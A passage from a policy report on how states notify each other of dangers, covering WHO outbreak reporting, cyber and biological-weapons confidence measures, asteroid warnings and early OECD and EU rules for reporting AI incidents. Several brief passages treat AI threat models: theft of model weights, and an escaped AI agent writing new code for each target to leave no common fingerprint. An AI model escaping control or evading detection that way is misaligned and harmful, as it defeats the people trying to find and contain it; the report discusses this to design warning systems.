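| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Probably not | Yes: ports might turn the ship away |
| Result | No clear duty | Notify |

The questions gave a clear answer by early May, but not in mid-April, when a warning would have been most useful. WHO's *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026) dates the illnesses to between 6 and 28 April. The second "yes" therefore probably came well before 2 May, but somebody had to connect the cases first.

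The ship raised another difficulty, because the main duty to notify covers only events within a state's own territory. The regulations partly fill this gap with a provision that states should report evidence, such as imported cases, of risks they identify elsewhere, within 24 hours if practicable.

Once WHO knew about the hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, the system worked well. WHO informed the 12 countries whose nationals had gone ashore (Donmez, *WHO says hantavirus outbreak on cruise ship*, 2026). By 2 July there had been 13 cases and three deaths, and every identified contact had completed 42 days of monitoring (WHO, *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations*, 2026). The virus spreads poorly between people, but with a more contagious one, the three weeks between the first death and the notification could have been disastrous.

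### Have warnings become faster?

In 2010, Chan and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure how quickly outbreaks were discovered and made public. For outbreaks listed in WHO's public bulletins, they worked out when the first patient fell ill, when somebody recognised the outbreak, and when the public heard about it. From 1996 to 2009, the median outbreak took 23 days to discover and 32 days to become public. These delays shrank by about 7% and 6% a year, respectively.

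*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the data to 347 outbreaks. The median was 20 days to discovery, 32 to public communication and 49 to a WHO bulletin. Progress had slowed, with discovery delays falling by an average of 5.5% a year and communication delays by only 2.5%. In Africa, the median was 27 days to discovery and 43 to public communication, compared with 5 and 19 in the Western Pacific.

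After the new regulations took effect in June 2007, an outbreak's chance of being discovered on any given day was 84% higher than before, but the regulations may not be the cause. When Kluberg and colleagues split the data at other years, the difference was largest at 2005, two years earlier. SARS itself, or the spread of the internet, may explain much of the improvement. The time it took to tell the public, the delay over which governments have the most control, did not change significantly after 2007.

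These figures measure when the public learned of an outbreak, which can be later than a confidential notification. They include only outbreaks that WHO eventually made public, so they omit any that a government successfully hid.

In 2026, slow discovery again let a disease spread before anyone reported it. WLRN's *World Health Organization declares Ebola outbreak in Congo a global health emergency* (2026) describes an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo that officials think began in late April. Authorities first reported it on Friday 15 May, and WHO declared an international emergency that Sunday. It would be hard to move much faster, yet there were already 336 suspected cases and 87 deaths. By 17 November the toll had passed 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO (2026). Better notification rules could have done little during the weeks when nobody knew there was an outbreak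 to report.

Some delays, though, are deliberate. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop examined reporting times from 1996 to 2014 in *Concealing Disease* and found evidence that delays came from governments' unwillingness to report, not just their inability. Most international help goes towards laboratories and surveillance, which don't make a government report an outbreak it already knows about and wants to conceal.

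Reluctance to report an outbreak can start with local officials, and a national focal point cannot pass on information they withhold. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, an epidemiologist recalls investigating cholera in a town that did not want to declare an outbreak because it depended on tourists. Others described politicians who worried about their credibility.

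### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic was the largest test of the regulations. WHO's members asked for an outside review, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, chaired by two former heads of government, published a detailed chronology in 2021.

Doctors in Wuhan noticed cases of unexplained pneumonia in December 2019. On 30 December the city's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals, and copies soon appeared online. WHO learned of the outbreak from public sources the next day, when a disease-monitoring service picked up a news report and staff in WHO's Beijing office found a bulletin on the commission's website. On 1 January WHO asked China to verify the reports. China replied on 3 January, about two days later and past the 24-hour limit, that it had 44 cases.

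WHO alerted other governments and published its first bulletin on 5 January. Chinese scientists made the virus's genome public on 11 January, and two days later Thailand confirmed the first case outside China. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree whether to recommend declaring an emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, by which time 18 other countries had cases.

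The procedure for using unofficial reports worked in this case. WHO knew about the outbreak within about a day of the leak, whereas after the first SARS cases it had waited almost three months for China's report. The system did much worse at establishing whether the disease was contagious, because only doctors and officials in Wuhan had the evidence, and a reply to a verification request can leave out the most important information.

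The Panel concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020. It was more critical of what followed, calling February a lost month because many governments waited for cases to arrive before they prepared. It also wanted WHO to have the power to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. WHO defended its record in January 2026, when the American government cited delays in sharing information as a reason for leaving. The Citizen's *WHO regrets US withdrawal, warns of global health risks* (2026) summarises WHO's reply that it had asked China for information at once and had alerted the world before China reported the first death on 11 January 2020. Both points are fair, but they concern the first alert, which was not the weakest part of the response.

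### South Africa reports Omicron

In November 2021, South Africa did almost everything the regulations require of a state. Its scientists identified a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus, and the country reported it to WHO on 24 November. The next day Britain announced that it would suspend flights from six southern African countries. The United States, European Union members and many others soon imposed their own bans, against WHO's advice. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

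The travel bans did little to keep Omicron out. Dutch laboratories later found it in samples they had collected on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported the variant. By the time the United States lifted its restrictions at the end of December, Omicron was causing most new infections there. The bans may have given some governments a few extra days, but South Africa, which had given the warning, bore most of the cost and received no compensation.

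South Africa would have gained a few days at most by staying silent, and its scientists' reputation would have suffered. Its laboratories belonged to an open scientific network, and researchers in Botswana and Hong Kong had already put matching sequences in a public database. A government with weaker laboratories, and no one else about to publish, might conclude from the same events that it should not report.

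### What a government gains by notifying

The choice comes down to a simple comparison. A state gains by notifying if the help it will receive, plus the expected cost of being found out if it keeps quiet, exceeds the cost of other countries' reactions:

H + p × F > R

H is the value of the help. F is the harm to the state, including late travel bans and lost trust, if others discover that it hid the outbreak, and p is the chance that they discover it. R is the harm from the bans and lost business that follow an honest report.

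Suppose reactions would cost a country $100 million, help is worth $20 million, and being found out would cost $150 million. If the chance of discovery is 40%, the left side is 20 + (0.4 × 150) = 80, which is less than 100, so the government does better by staying silent. Reporting and silence work out equal when the chance is about 53%. The table changes one figure at a time. All amounts are invented and in millions of dollars.

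| Situation | H | p | F | H + p × F | R | Better to notify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 40% | 150 | 80 | 100 | No |
| Better outside monitoring | 20 | 60% | 150 | 110 | 100 | Yes |
| More help | 45 | 40% | 150 | 105 | 100 | Yes |
| Milder reactions | 20 | 40% | 150 | 80 | 70 | Yes |
| A danger that leaves few traces | 20 | 10% | 150 | 35 | 100 | No |

The last row most closely resembles the theft of an AI model's weights. At a 10% chance of discovery, a state would benefit from honesty only if help were worth more than $85 million or the reactions cost less than $35 million.

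Malani and Laxminarayan use a more elaborate model, a game between a country, its trading partners and WHO. The country first decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks. If it finds one, it chooses whether to report it. A report brings both medical aid from WHO and trade sanctions from the partners. The outbreak then either dies out or grows into an epidemic, and aid makes an epidemic less likely.

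In the basic model, the country reports an outbreak if the sanctions would cost it no more than the epidemic losses the aid is expected to prevent. For example, if aid lowers the chance of an epidemic from 30% to 10%, and an epidemic would cost $400 million, the aid is worth 20% of $400 million, or $80 million. If sanctions would cost $100 million, the country would not report the outbreak.

Malani and Laxminarayan's most surprising result is that sanctions on countries that have reported nothing can encourage reporting. In 2005 Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries, which they count as a precaution against outbreaks that might not yet have been discovered. If such precautions already cost a silent country $30 million, reporting adds only $70 million to its losses, and reporting becomes the better choice. In the simple formula, a silent country risks losses because somebody may discover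 its outbreak, while in their model it loses money because its neighbours are already suspicious. In both cases, the government compares its losses from reporting with its losses from staying silent, and outsiders can change both amounts.

The model also implies that better detection may not always help. If tests become more accurate, trading partners will take a positive report more seriously and impose harsher sanctions, and they will relax towards countries that report nothing. Both changes make governments less willing to report. A government that does not intend to report has no reason to look for outbreaks, so surveillance suffers too. The published version, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), adds that informal surveillance, such as news reports and rumours, is less likely to discourage disclosure. This is an argument for WHO's power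 to use unofficial sources.

They suggest that WHO could also audit countries' surveillance. Safe countries would want an audit to escape precautionary sanctions. Suspicion would then fall more heavily on those that refused, and under certain conditions nearly all of them would request audits too, one after another.

The model simplifies several things. The players meet only once, so they can't build a reputation for honesty. It treats each government as a single decision-maker, although the official who would be blamed for an outbreak may gain nothing from the aid. It also assumes that sanctions slow the disease, whereas WHO generally thinks that travel bans offer little extra protection. About a quarter of states still imposed trade or travel barriers during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. For a government deciding whether to report an outbreak, whether such barriers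 are justified matters much less than whether it will face them.

There is some evidence that incentives of this kind matter. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (2014), Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani studied meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements from 1988. Reporting then fell, especially in countries that had earlier reported relatively few cases. After a vaccine supply scheme was set up in 1996, reporting rose among countries that had not previously reported outbreaks.

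Both changes went in the direction the formula predicts, since the first gave countries more to lose by reporting and the second gave them more help. Other explanations are possible. Vaccinating pilgrims may have prevented some cases, and the very large epidemic that struck the region in 1996 would have been difficult to hide. Still, the study is one of the few that test the effects of help and restrictions separately, and it suggests that a promise of vaccines can do more to encourage honest reporting than a legal deadline.

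### The reforms after COVID-19

WHO's members adopted amendments to the regulations in June 2024. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", as well as a committee to oversee implementation and a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for it. WHO (2024) sent the amendments to governments on 19 September 2024, and they took effect a year later for states that had not rejected them. The Ebola outbreak of May 2026 was an early occasion to declare a pandemic emergency, but the director-general decided that it did not meet the criteria.

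The amendments changed the notification deadline very little. In proposals compiled by WHO (2023), Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand all wanted Article 6, which contains the duty to notify, to set a 48-hour limit on the assessment. The final wording, reproduced in a Council of the EU document, still gives states 24 hours from the assessment to notify and sets no limit on the assessment. The 48-hour limit remains only in an annex on the capacities that countries should have, so a government that wants more time can take longer over its assessment.

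The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, saying they could interfere with its "sovereign right to make health policy", according to Al Jazeera's *US withdraws from WHO pandemic response reforms* (2025). President Trump had already given notice in January 2025 that the country would leave WHO, and the United States considers its withdrawal effective as of 22 January 2026. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* notes that the country had provided about 20% of WHO's operating budget and left $278 million in unpaid dues. WHO considers the withdrawal incomplete until the United States pays.

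WHO's constitution has no exit clause, as Health Policy Watch reports in *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. The United States was absent from the annual assembly for the first time in May 2026, and the other members suspended its voting rights for 2027 over its unpaid dues, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. They also took note of Argentina's notice of withdrawal. As of late 2026, the members had not settled whether a country that has left in this way still owes WHO notifications under the 2005 regulations.

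The United States says it will deal directly with other countries on disease surveillance. That may work with close partners, but direct arrangements have no obvious equivalent of WHO's confidential bulletins to nearly every government. HealthDay's *Ebola Outbreaks in Africa Trigger Global Health Emergency, U.S. Travel Warnings* (2026) raised the possibility that the country would lose access to information about the Ebola outbreak because of its withdrawal from WHO. The same week, the United States restricted entry because of the outbreak, although WHO had advised countries not to close their borders.

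The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty, deals with what countries receive in return for sharing. The assembly adopted it in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions and without the United States, as the Washington Post's *WHO signs international pandemic response treaty without the U.S* reported. It leaves the duty to notify in the existing regulations. Its most contested part is a system under which countries would rapidly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences and receive a fair share of the resulting vaccines and treatments.

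Negotiators have yet to agree on the annex that would set up this system. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* describes the dispute as of July 2026. Richer countries wanted users to have anonymous access to the sequences, which would leave poorer countries with no guarantee of receiving products made from their data. Poorer countries are trying to make H in the formula a legal entitlement, because in real emergencies it has tended to depend on goodwill.

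No country can sign the treaty until the annex is finished, and the treaty then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to C-Fam's *U.S. Absent as World Health Assembly Adopts Pandemic Treaty*. Negotiators missed their original target of May 2026. In November they recommitted to finishing the annex in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Until then, a government that reports an outbreak has a clear legal duty to share what it knows but cannot enforce a claim to anything in return.

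## Warnings about secret or uncertain dangers: cyber incidents, biological declarations and asteroids

A government that hides an outbreak is usually protecting its trade or reputation. It may also hide a cyberattack because revealing what it knows could harm its own spies. Many AI incidents happen on computer networks and would raise the same problem.

### Why governments keep quiet about cyberattacks

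It is often unclear who is behind a cyberattack. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The attackers had planted clues that pointed to North Korean hackers, and some analysts initially believed them. In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. A government that had quickly warned others of a North Korean attack would have accused the wrong country. It could have described the software without naming anyone, but officials often want to know who is responsible before they say anything.

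A warning can also expose its source. Dutch journalists reported in 2018 that their country's intelligence service had watched a Russian hacking group from inside the group's network and had warned the United States about its attacks. If the Dutch had warned every UN member, the hackers would soon have learned that someone was watching. Allies therefore tend to get detailed warnings, while other countries get vague ones or none.

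Governments also exploit some of the software flaws they find. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen its tools. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, in effect warning the whole world without any diplomacy. Many organisations had still not installed it in May, when an attack called WannaCry used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. An agency that learned how to defeat the safeguards of a foreign AI model would be similarly tempted to keep the method to itself.

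A government that requires companies to report security flaws to it can still be tempted to exploit them. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the authorities within 48 hours. A year later, Microsoft suggested that Chinese state hackers were probably benefiting from these reports.

Secrecy adds a cost to the comparison that a government makes before reporting an outbreak. If S is the value of what it would give up by revealing what it knows, it gains by notifying only if:

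H + p × F > R + S

In the earlier example with more help, the left side was $105 million and R was $100 million, so reporting was barely worthwhile. A secret worth $10 million would make silence the better choice.

### Voluntary measures in Europe and at the UN

The 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States, Russia and Ukraine, agreed on eleven confidence-building measures for cyberspace in 2013 and added five more in 2016. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) explains that such measures are meant to reduce misunderstandings and other sources of tension between states.

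Three of the OSCE measures matter most for warnings. Members hold consultations when an incident could cause political or military tension. They name contact points and update them every year. Under the last of the 2016 measures, they encourage responsible reporting of software flaws and share information about fixes. All of this is voluntary, and no measure sets a trigger or deadline for telling another country about an attack.

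interface's *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* values regional bodies because they bring together friendly states and neighbours with strained relations. The OSCE has kept its members' cyber officials in touch through some very bad years, and in June 2026 its contact points held their sixth annual meeting. But good contacts can't produce a warning from the attacker. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, which also cut the remote link to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia. The government that knew most about the danger to Germany had every reason to stay silent.

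A UN expert group agreed on a broader set of eleven voluntary norms in 2015. Under one of them, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. Governments still have wide latitude to keep secret the flaws they want to exploit. In later UN talks, an unusual alliance of China, the Netherlands, Czechia and Singapore supported making vulnerability reporting a global confidence-building measure, but the proposal did not make the final list of eight. Dominioni finds that governments were generally reluctant to accept measures they saw as intrusive. Proposals for compulsory message templates, openness about cyber capabilities and a council to decide who was behind attacks also failed to win wide support.

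### The UN's Points of Contact Directory

The UN talks did produce a directory of people to call. The expert group had recommended one in 2015, Russia promoted the idea, and states agreed to create it in 2022. The Global Points of Contact Directory opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. By July 2026 it had 125, according to Russia's statement in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*.

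States are encouraged to name both a diplomatic and a technical contact. PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?* describes Russia's original plan, in which the diplomatic contact would arrange consultations and handle political issues, and the technical contact would share data about threats and incidents.

States have not agreed on what a message between the Directory's contacts should contain. The UN's disarmament office, which runs the Directory, circulated a sample template in March 2025, but states did not adopt it. Thailand wants a template to show how urgent and how confidential a message is. Russia wants the technical contacts to receive precise technical data. For now the sender decides what to include, which can be anything from a full account of an attack to a single sentence asking for a call.

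The disarmament office tests the Directory every six months by emailing all the contacts without notice and asking for a reply within 48 hours. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) records a meeting at which an official gave the results of the December 2024 test.

| Result | Contacts | Share of 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Replied within 48 hours | 179 | 64% |
| Replied late | 22 | 8% |
| Did not reply | 67 | 24% |
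| Not accounted for in the briefing | 13 | 5% |

In 46 of the 112 states then registered, every contact replied. In another 46 only some did, and in 20 nobody did. At least one contact replied in 92 countries, slightly fewer than half of the UN's members. The test fell shortly before Christmas, which may have lowered the numbers, but attackers also tend to strike around holidays. The 48 hours allowed for a reply is also a very long time during a fast-moving cyberattack.

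The first full exercise, in March 2025, ran online, in English, in three-hour sessions. Diplomats and technicians exchanged information about an invented incident. This gave them useful practice in finding the right person and asking sensible questions, but it could not show whether a government would reveal anything about a real attack if doing so would embarrass it or expose its sources.

On 11 July 2025, states agreed by consensus to replace their temporary talks with the UN's first permanent mechanism on cyber security (Meyer, 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). The Directory moved into this Global Mechanism, which will hold plenary sessions every year and a review every five years. Its mandate includes regular contact tests and exercises.

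At the first substantive session, in July 2026, governments differed over how to use the Directory. Russia complained of "dead contacts" and said that other governments had ignored its requests for political reasons. It sees the Directory as an alternative to public accusations about who carried out an attack. Germany said that an unnamed state kept sending the same message even after German officials had replied and directed it to the right authority. Australia didn't want anyone to overwhelm contact points or create unreasonable expectations of a response. Germany went further and argued that confidence-building measures should avoid "entering the field of expectations, or even obligations".

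The Directory is a weak notification system. It supplies contact points but doesn't specify when states must warn each other or what a warning must contain, and a contact who never answers a real request breaks no rule. *EU Statement* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), presents it as a tool for states that have no other way to reach each other. That purpose is modest but worthwhile, especially for governments outside the main alliances. The United States and Russia, by contrast, already had an agreement to use their nuclear risk line for cyber incidents.

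Each new channel also needs staff. Vanuatu pointed out that the same few officials have to run its part in the UN Directory, a separate 24-hour network for cybercrime, regional arrangements and links between technical teams. In a small country, those officials would probably have to run a new AI contact point as well.

*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) recommends adapting existing cyber arrangements to AI-driven attacks where possible before creating new ones. It also lists slowness among the failings of cyber diplomacy. The directory opened nine years after it was recommended, and governments were still arguing about the template two years later.

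### How technical teams warn each other

Most practical cyber warnings travel between computer emergency response teams (CERTs), groups of specialists who respond to attacks on a country, a company or a university. Many CERTs belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association founded in 1990.

Suppose a hospital in one country finds malicious software on its network. The national cyber incident team extracts a digital fingerprint of the file and the address of the server that controls it. It sends both to its counterparts abroad, with advice on removing the software. The counterparts search their own networks for the fingerprint and block the server. The exchange can take a few hours, and nobody has to say who carried out the attack.

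The sender also marks how widely the message may be shared, using a colour code called the Traffic Light Protocol. Red means only the named recipients may see it. Amber means they may also share it with people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know. Green means they may share it with the wider security community, and clear means anyone may publish it. The code is not legally binding, but a team that ignores it will soon stop receiving useful messages.

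Tonga credited relationships of this kind with bringing rapid help after an attack on its health system in 2025. It later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those responsible, which shows that an accusation can wait until after the emergency. The Dominican Republic drew a similar lesson from a ransomware crisis in its region, in which criminals had disabled public services. It told the UN session that diplomatic measures had helped build trust beforehand, but direct technical cooperation had been key to the response.

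Under a 2015 UN norm meant to keep these teams out of conflicts, states should not attack them or use them for attacks. The teams still depend partly on politics. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members, which cut some technical links just as the risk of dangerous misunderstandings rose.

For AI, the most useful part of this practice is that it separates facts from blame. A government could tell others how to recognise an escaped AI agent without admitting whose it was. But the agent may be harder to describe than a conventional attacker, who often reuses the same file. An AI agent can write new code for each target and leave no common fingerprint. Teams would then have to share patterns of behaviour, which are harder to search for and easier to mistake for something harmless.

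### Biological declarations that many states skip

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. It has no inspectors, and negotiations on a verification system collapsed in 2001. Its members have relied instead on annual declarations, which they introduced in 1987 and expanded in 1991.

The forms cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories, relevant laws and past weapons programmes. They are meant to make ordinary activities familiar, so that other countries are less likely to mistake a vaccine plant for a weapons factory. The forms are due each April for the previous calendar year, so a country could meet the deadline and still leave a January laboratory accident unreported for 15 months.

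Fewer than half of the members filed a declaration in a typical year during the 2010s. The number has since risen to around 100 out of more than 180, but dozens still file nothing. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues) also identifies doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate, a lack of analysis, and restrictions on who can read them. The official list, the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions*, makes a declaration public only if the state that filed it consents.

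Many of the states that don't submit declarations probably have nothing alarming to hide. Filling in the forms takes work from several ministries and brings few obvious benefits, and there is no penalty for skipping them. Because so many harmless states don't submit them, a missing declaration is almost no evidence that a state is dangerous.

States can also file misleading declarations. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet Union filed declarations from 1987 without revealing its enormous biological weapons programme, and it was 1992 before the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's role in the Sverdlovsk deaths. Other members had no reliable way to check the declarations because there were no inspectors.

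Annual declarations about advanced AI might get higher participation than biological declarations, because only a few countries have frontier developers and an empty entry from one of them would be conspicuous. But those countries would also have the most to conceal. For declarations to support urgent warnings, someone has to compare them with other evidence and ask about the gaps. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention were still discussing draft measures on transparency and verification in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

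### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Nobody has a motive to hide an asteroid, but early observations are too imprecise to show whether it will hit the Earth. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories, space agencies and other institutions, therefore issues a warning when an asteroid larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact. The network had 61 signatories from 28 countries in February 2025. Its warnings come from scientists and reach governments through the UN, so no government has to decide whether to give one.

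On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile spotted an asteroid that astronomers named 2024 YR4. It was probably between 40 and 90 metres wide, and it had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032.

| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Just over 1% | The asteroid crossed the threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issued its first formal warning |
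| 18 February | 3.1% | The estimate peaked |
| 21 February | Below 1% | IAWN kept checking before it announced anything |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN issued the all-clear |

Three centres, run by or linked to NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), separately calculated the probability of an impact. They were already comparing results when it was about 0.5%. IAWN (2025) records that they checked for timing errors, bad measurements and differences caused by their software. The formal warning came two days after the probability crossed the threshold, and the UN's space office forwarded it to national delegations.

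The warning, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), listed the places at risk, which lay in a band from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. An impact could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. IAWN said the probability might rise to a few tens of percent by April, but would more likely fall back below 1%.

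The risk tripled shortly before it vanished, which is normal as measurements improve. Suppose measurements place the asteroid somewhere on a line 1,270,000 kilometres long that crosses the Earth, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of impact is 12,700 ÷ 1,270,000, or 1%. Better measurements shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 12,700 ÷ 410,000, or 3.1%. When another measurement shortens the line so that it no longer reaches the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. The real calculation does not treat every point as equally likely, but the chance rises and falls in much the same way.

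At its meeting on 4 February, IAWN had decided to issue further notices if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid became too faint to see. The 10% level is also the agreed point for governments to start planning on the ground. A separate group of space agencies, which plans missions to deflect asteroids, judged it was too early to act. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) then withdrew the warning under the network's rule. A small chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon remained until new observations ruled it out in March 2026.

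### Why the false alarm did little harm

The warning proved unnecessary but did not discredit IAWN, which had given only a 1.3% chance of impact. If such estimates are accurate, about 99 of every 100 asteroids with a 1% chance of impact will miss. IAWN had told governments that a miss was likely, and it announced the end of the threat as formally as it had issued the warning. It also estimated that an asteroid of this size should reach a 1% chance of impact only about once in 50 years, so governments are unlikely to tire of such warnings.

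The first warning also placed little burden on governments, which had almost eight years before the possible impact and did not yet have to evacuate anyone or launch anything. An AI warning might leave them only hours, in which case they would have to take disruptive precautions before knowing whether the danger was real.

Astronomers could check each other's work because observatories around the world sent their measurements to a common centre. ESA published daily updates to the probability of an impact. When an AI model behaves dangerously, however, the records of what happened usually belong to the company that made it or the organisation using it. Outsiders may have to accept the company's account, and a government may be unable to share the evidence without revealing commercial or military secrets.

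Nobody was to blame for the asteroid either. No country lost trade or faced sanctions because a telescope on its territory had found it, so R and S in the reporting formula were both close to zero. But a government that reports an escaped AI agent may be admitting that its regulator failed or that one of its leading companies broke the law, and it may face claims for damage abroad.

Finally, the three centres used the same well-tested laws of motion and could trace most disagreements to particular data or assumptions. AI researchers have no comparable method for turning a model's test results into the probability of a disaster. Two competent teams could study the same model and estimate that probability at 0.1% and 10%, with no agreed way to decide between them. People can also change their plans in response to a warning, as thieves might if they learned that a government was looking for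 a stolen model.

A precise 1% trigger for AI would therefore be mostly guesswork, and observable events, such as a confirmed theft of model weights, would be safer triggers. Some of the asteroid procedure would still work well for AI. The sender could state how confident it was, give a date for the next update, and decide in advance what evidence would lead it to withdraw the warning.

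## How governments began to learn of AI incidents, 2023 to 2025

A government can warn others only about the AI incidents it knows of, and in early 2023 most governments had no regular way to learn of them. A company could fix a serious failure in its AI model without telling anyone, whereas pilots had a form for reporting near misses and an office to send it to.

At first, governments relied largely on companies' promises. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared leading developers. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than a basic level of protection. Google DeepMind aimed to tell governments about any model that posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. The Institute found no similar commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. These promises concern what a model can do, so a company could keep them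 and still not report an incident.

### The OECD's definitions

Governments also lacked a shared definition of an AI incident. The OECD set up an expert group on the subject in January 2023 and published definitions in May 2024. Its 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies and do not include China.

Under these definitions, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

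It is an incident when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, and a hazard when the car runs a red light but hits nobody. The theft of a model's weights is best classed as a hazard until somebody uses the model to do damage.

Both definitions are very broad. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who lost 830,000 euros to fraudsters who used AI-generated images to pose as Brad Pitt. That fraud counts as an AI incident, as would an AI-driven attack on a power grid. Such broad definitions make sense for collecting lessons but not for urgent warnings, because foreign ministries don't want one about every online fraud.

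### A form with 29 fields

The OECD followed the definitions with a standard report form in February 2025, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). Perset and colleagues began with 88 possible fields from four existing schemes, including an independent incident database and an OECD website for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three schemes and added 19 they thought essential. Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory.

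| Mandatory fields | Some optional fields that another government would want |
|---|---|
| Title | Date of the first known occurrence |
| Description | Country where it happened |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Name and version of the system |
| Who is submitting the report | Organisation that developed or used the system |
| Supporting material | Any link to critical infrastructure |
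| Severity, from "hazard" to "disaster" | How autonomously the system could act |
| Type of harm | Actions taken so far |

A report could therefore be complete without a date, a country, or the name of the system or its maker. Leaving these details optional makes some sense, because the form is meant for anyone, and an injured customer may not know which model a product uses. Perset and colleagues also expect some authorities to make more fields mandatory, and governments that wanted to use the form for warnings would have to do so. They would also have to add a deadline and a recipient, since the framework only standardises the contents of a report and does not require anyone to send one.

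### A monitor that reads the news

Since 2023 the OECD has also run the AI Incidents Monitor, a public website that finds incidents in the news. The site follows outlets that the OECD considers reputable, chosen using a web traffic ranking that Amazon discontinued in 2022. Software groups articles about the same event, classifies the event as an incident or a hazard, and writes a short summary that explains the classification.

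The software classifies some entries oddly. One entry, the OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks*, covers talks between the two governments on preventing the misuse of AI. The monitor labelled the talks an AI hazard because the misuse they were meant to prevent could plausibly cause harm, so a count of hazards in the database would include some attempts to reduce them. The monitor also misspelled the name of the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

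A bigger weakness is that the monitor finds only what journalists have already published. It tends to miss thefts that companies have kept quiet, and it picks up more incidents in countries with a large and free press. A rise in entries may mean that AI is causing more harm, or that newspapers have become more interested in it. The OECD also planned to let outsiders submit reports, which would help with incidents too small or too technical to make the news.

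Press monitoring can still be valuable, as it was for WHO at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. But the OECD, unlike WHO, has no legal power to ask a government to verify what the monitor finds.

### Laws that oblige companies to report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that only China and the European Union had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California and New York were still considering bills. By December 2026 both had laws, though New York's had not yet taken effect.

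| Rule and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Company's deadline | Recipient | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (applies since August 2025) | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No fixed duty to tell other states |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, since 2025) | As for Article 55, with theft of weights named | 2 to 15 days | As for Article 55 | As for Article 55 |
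| EU AI Act, Article 73 (applies since August 2026, but with little effect yet) | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Authority of the member state where it happened | That authority must immediately notify the European Commission |
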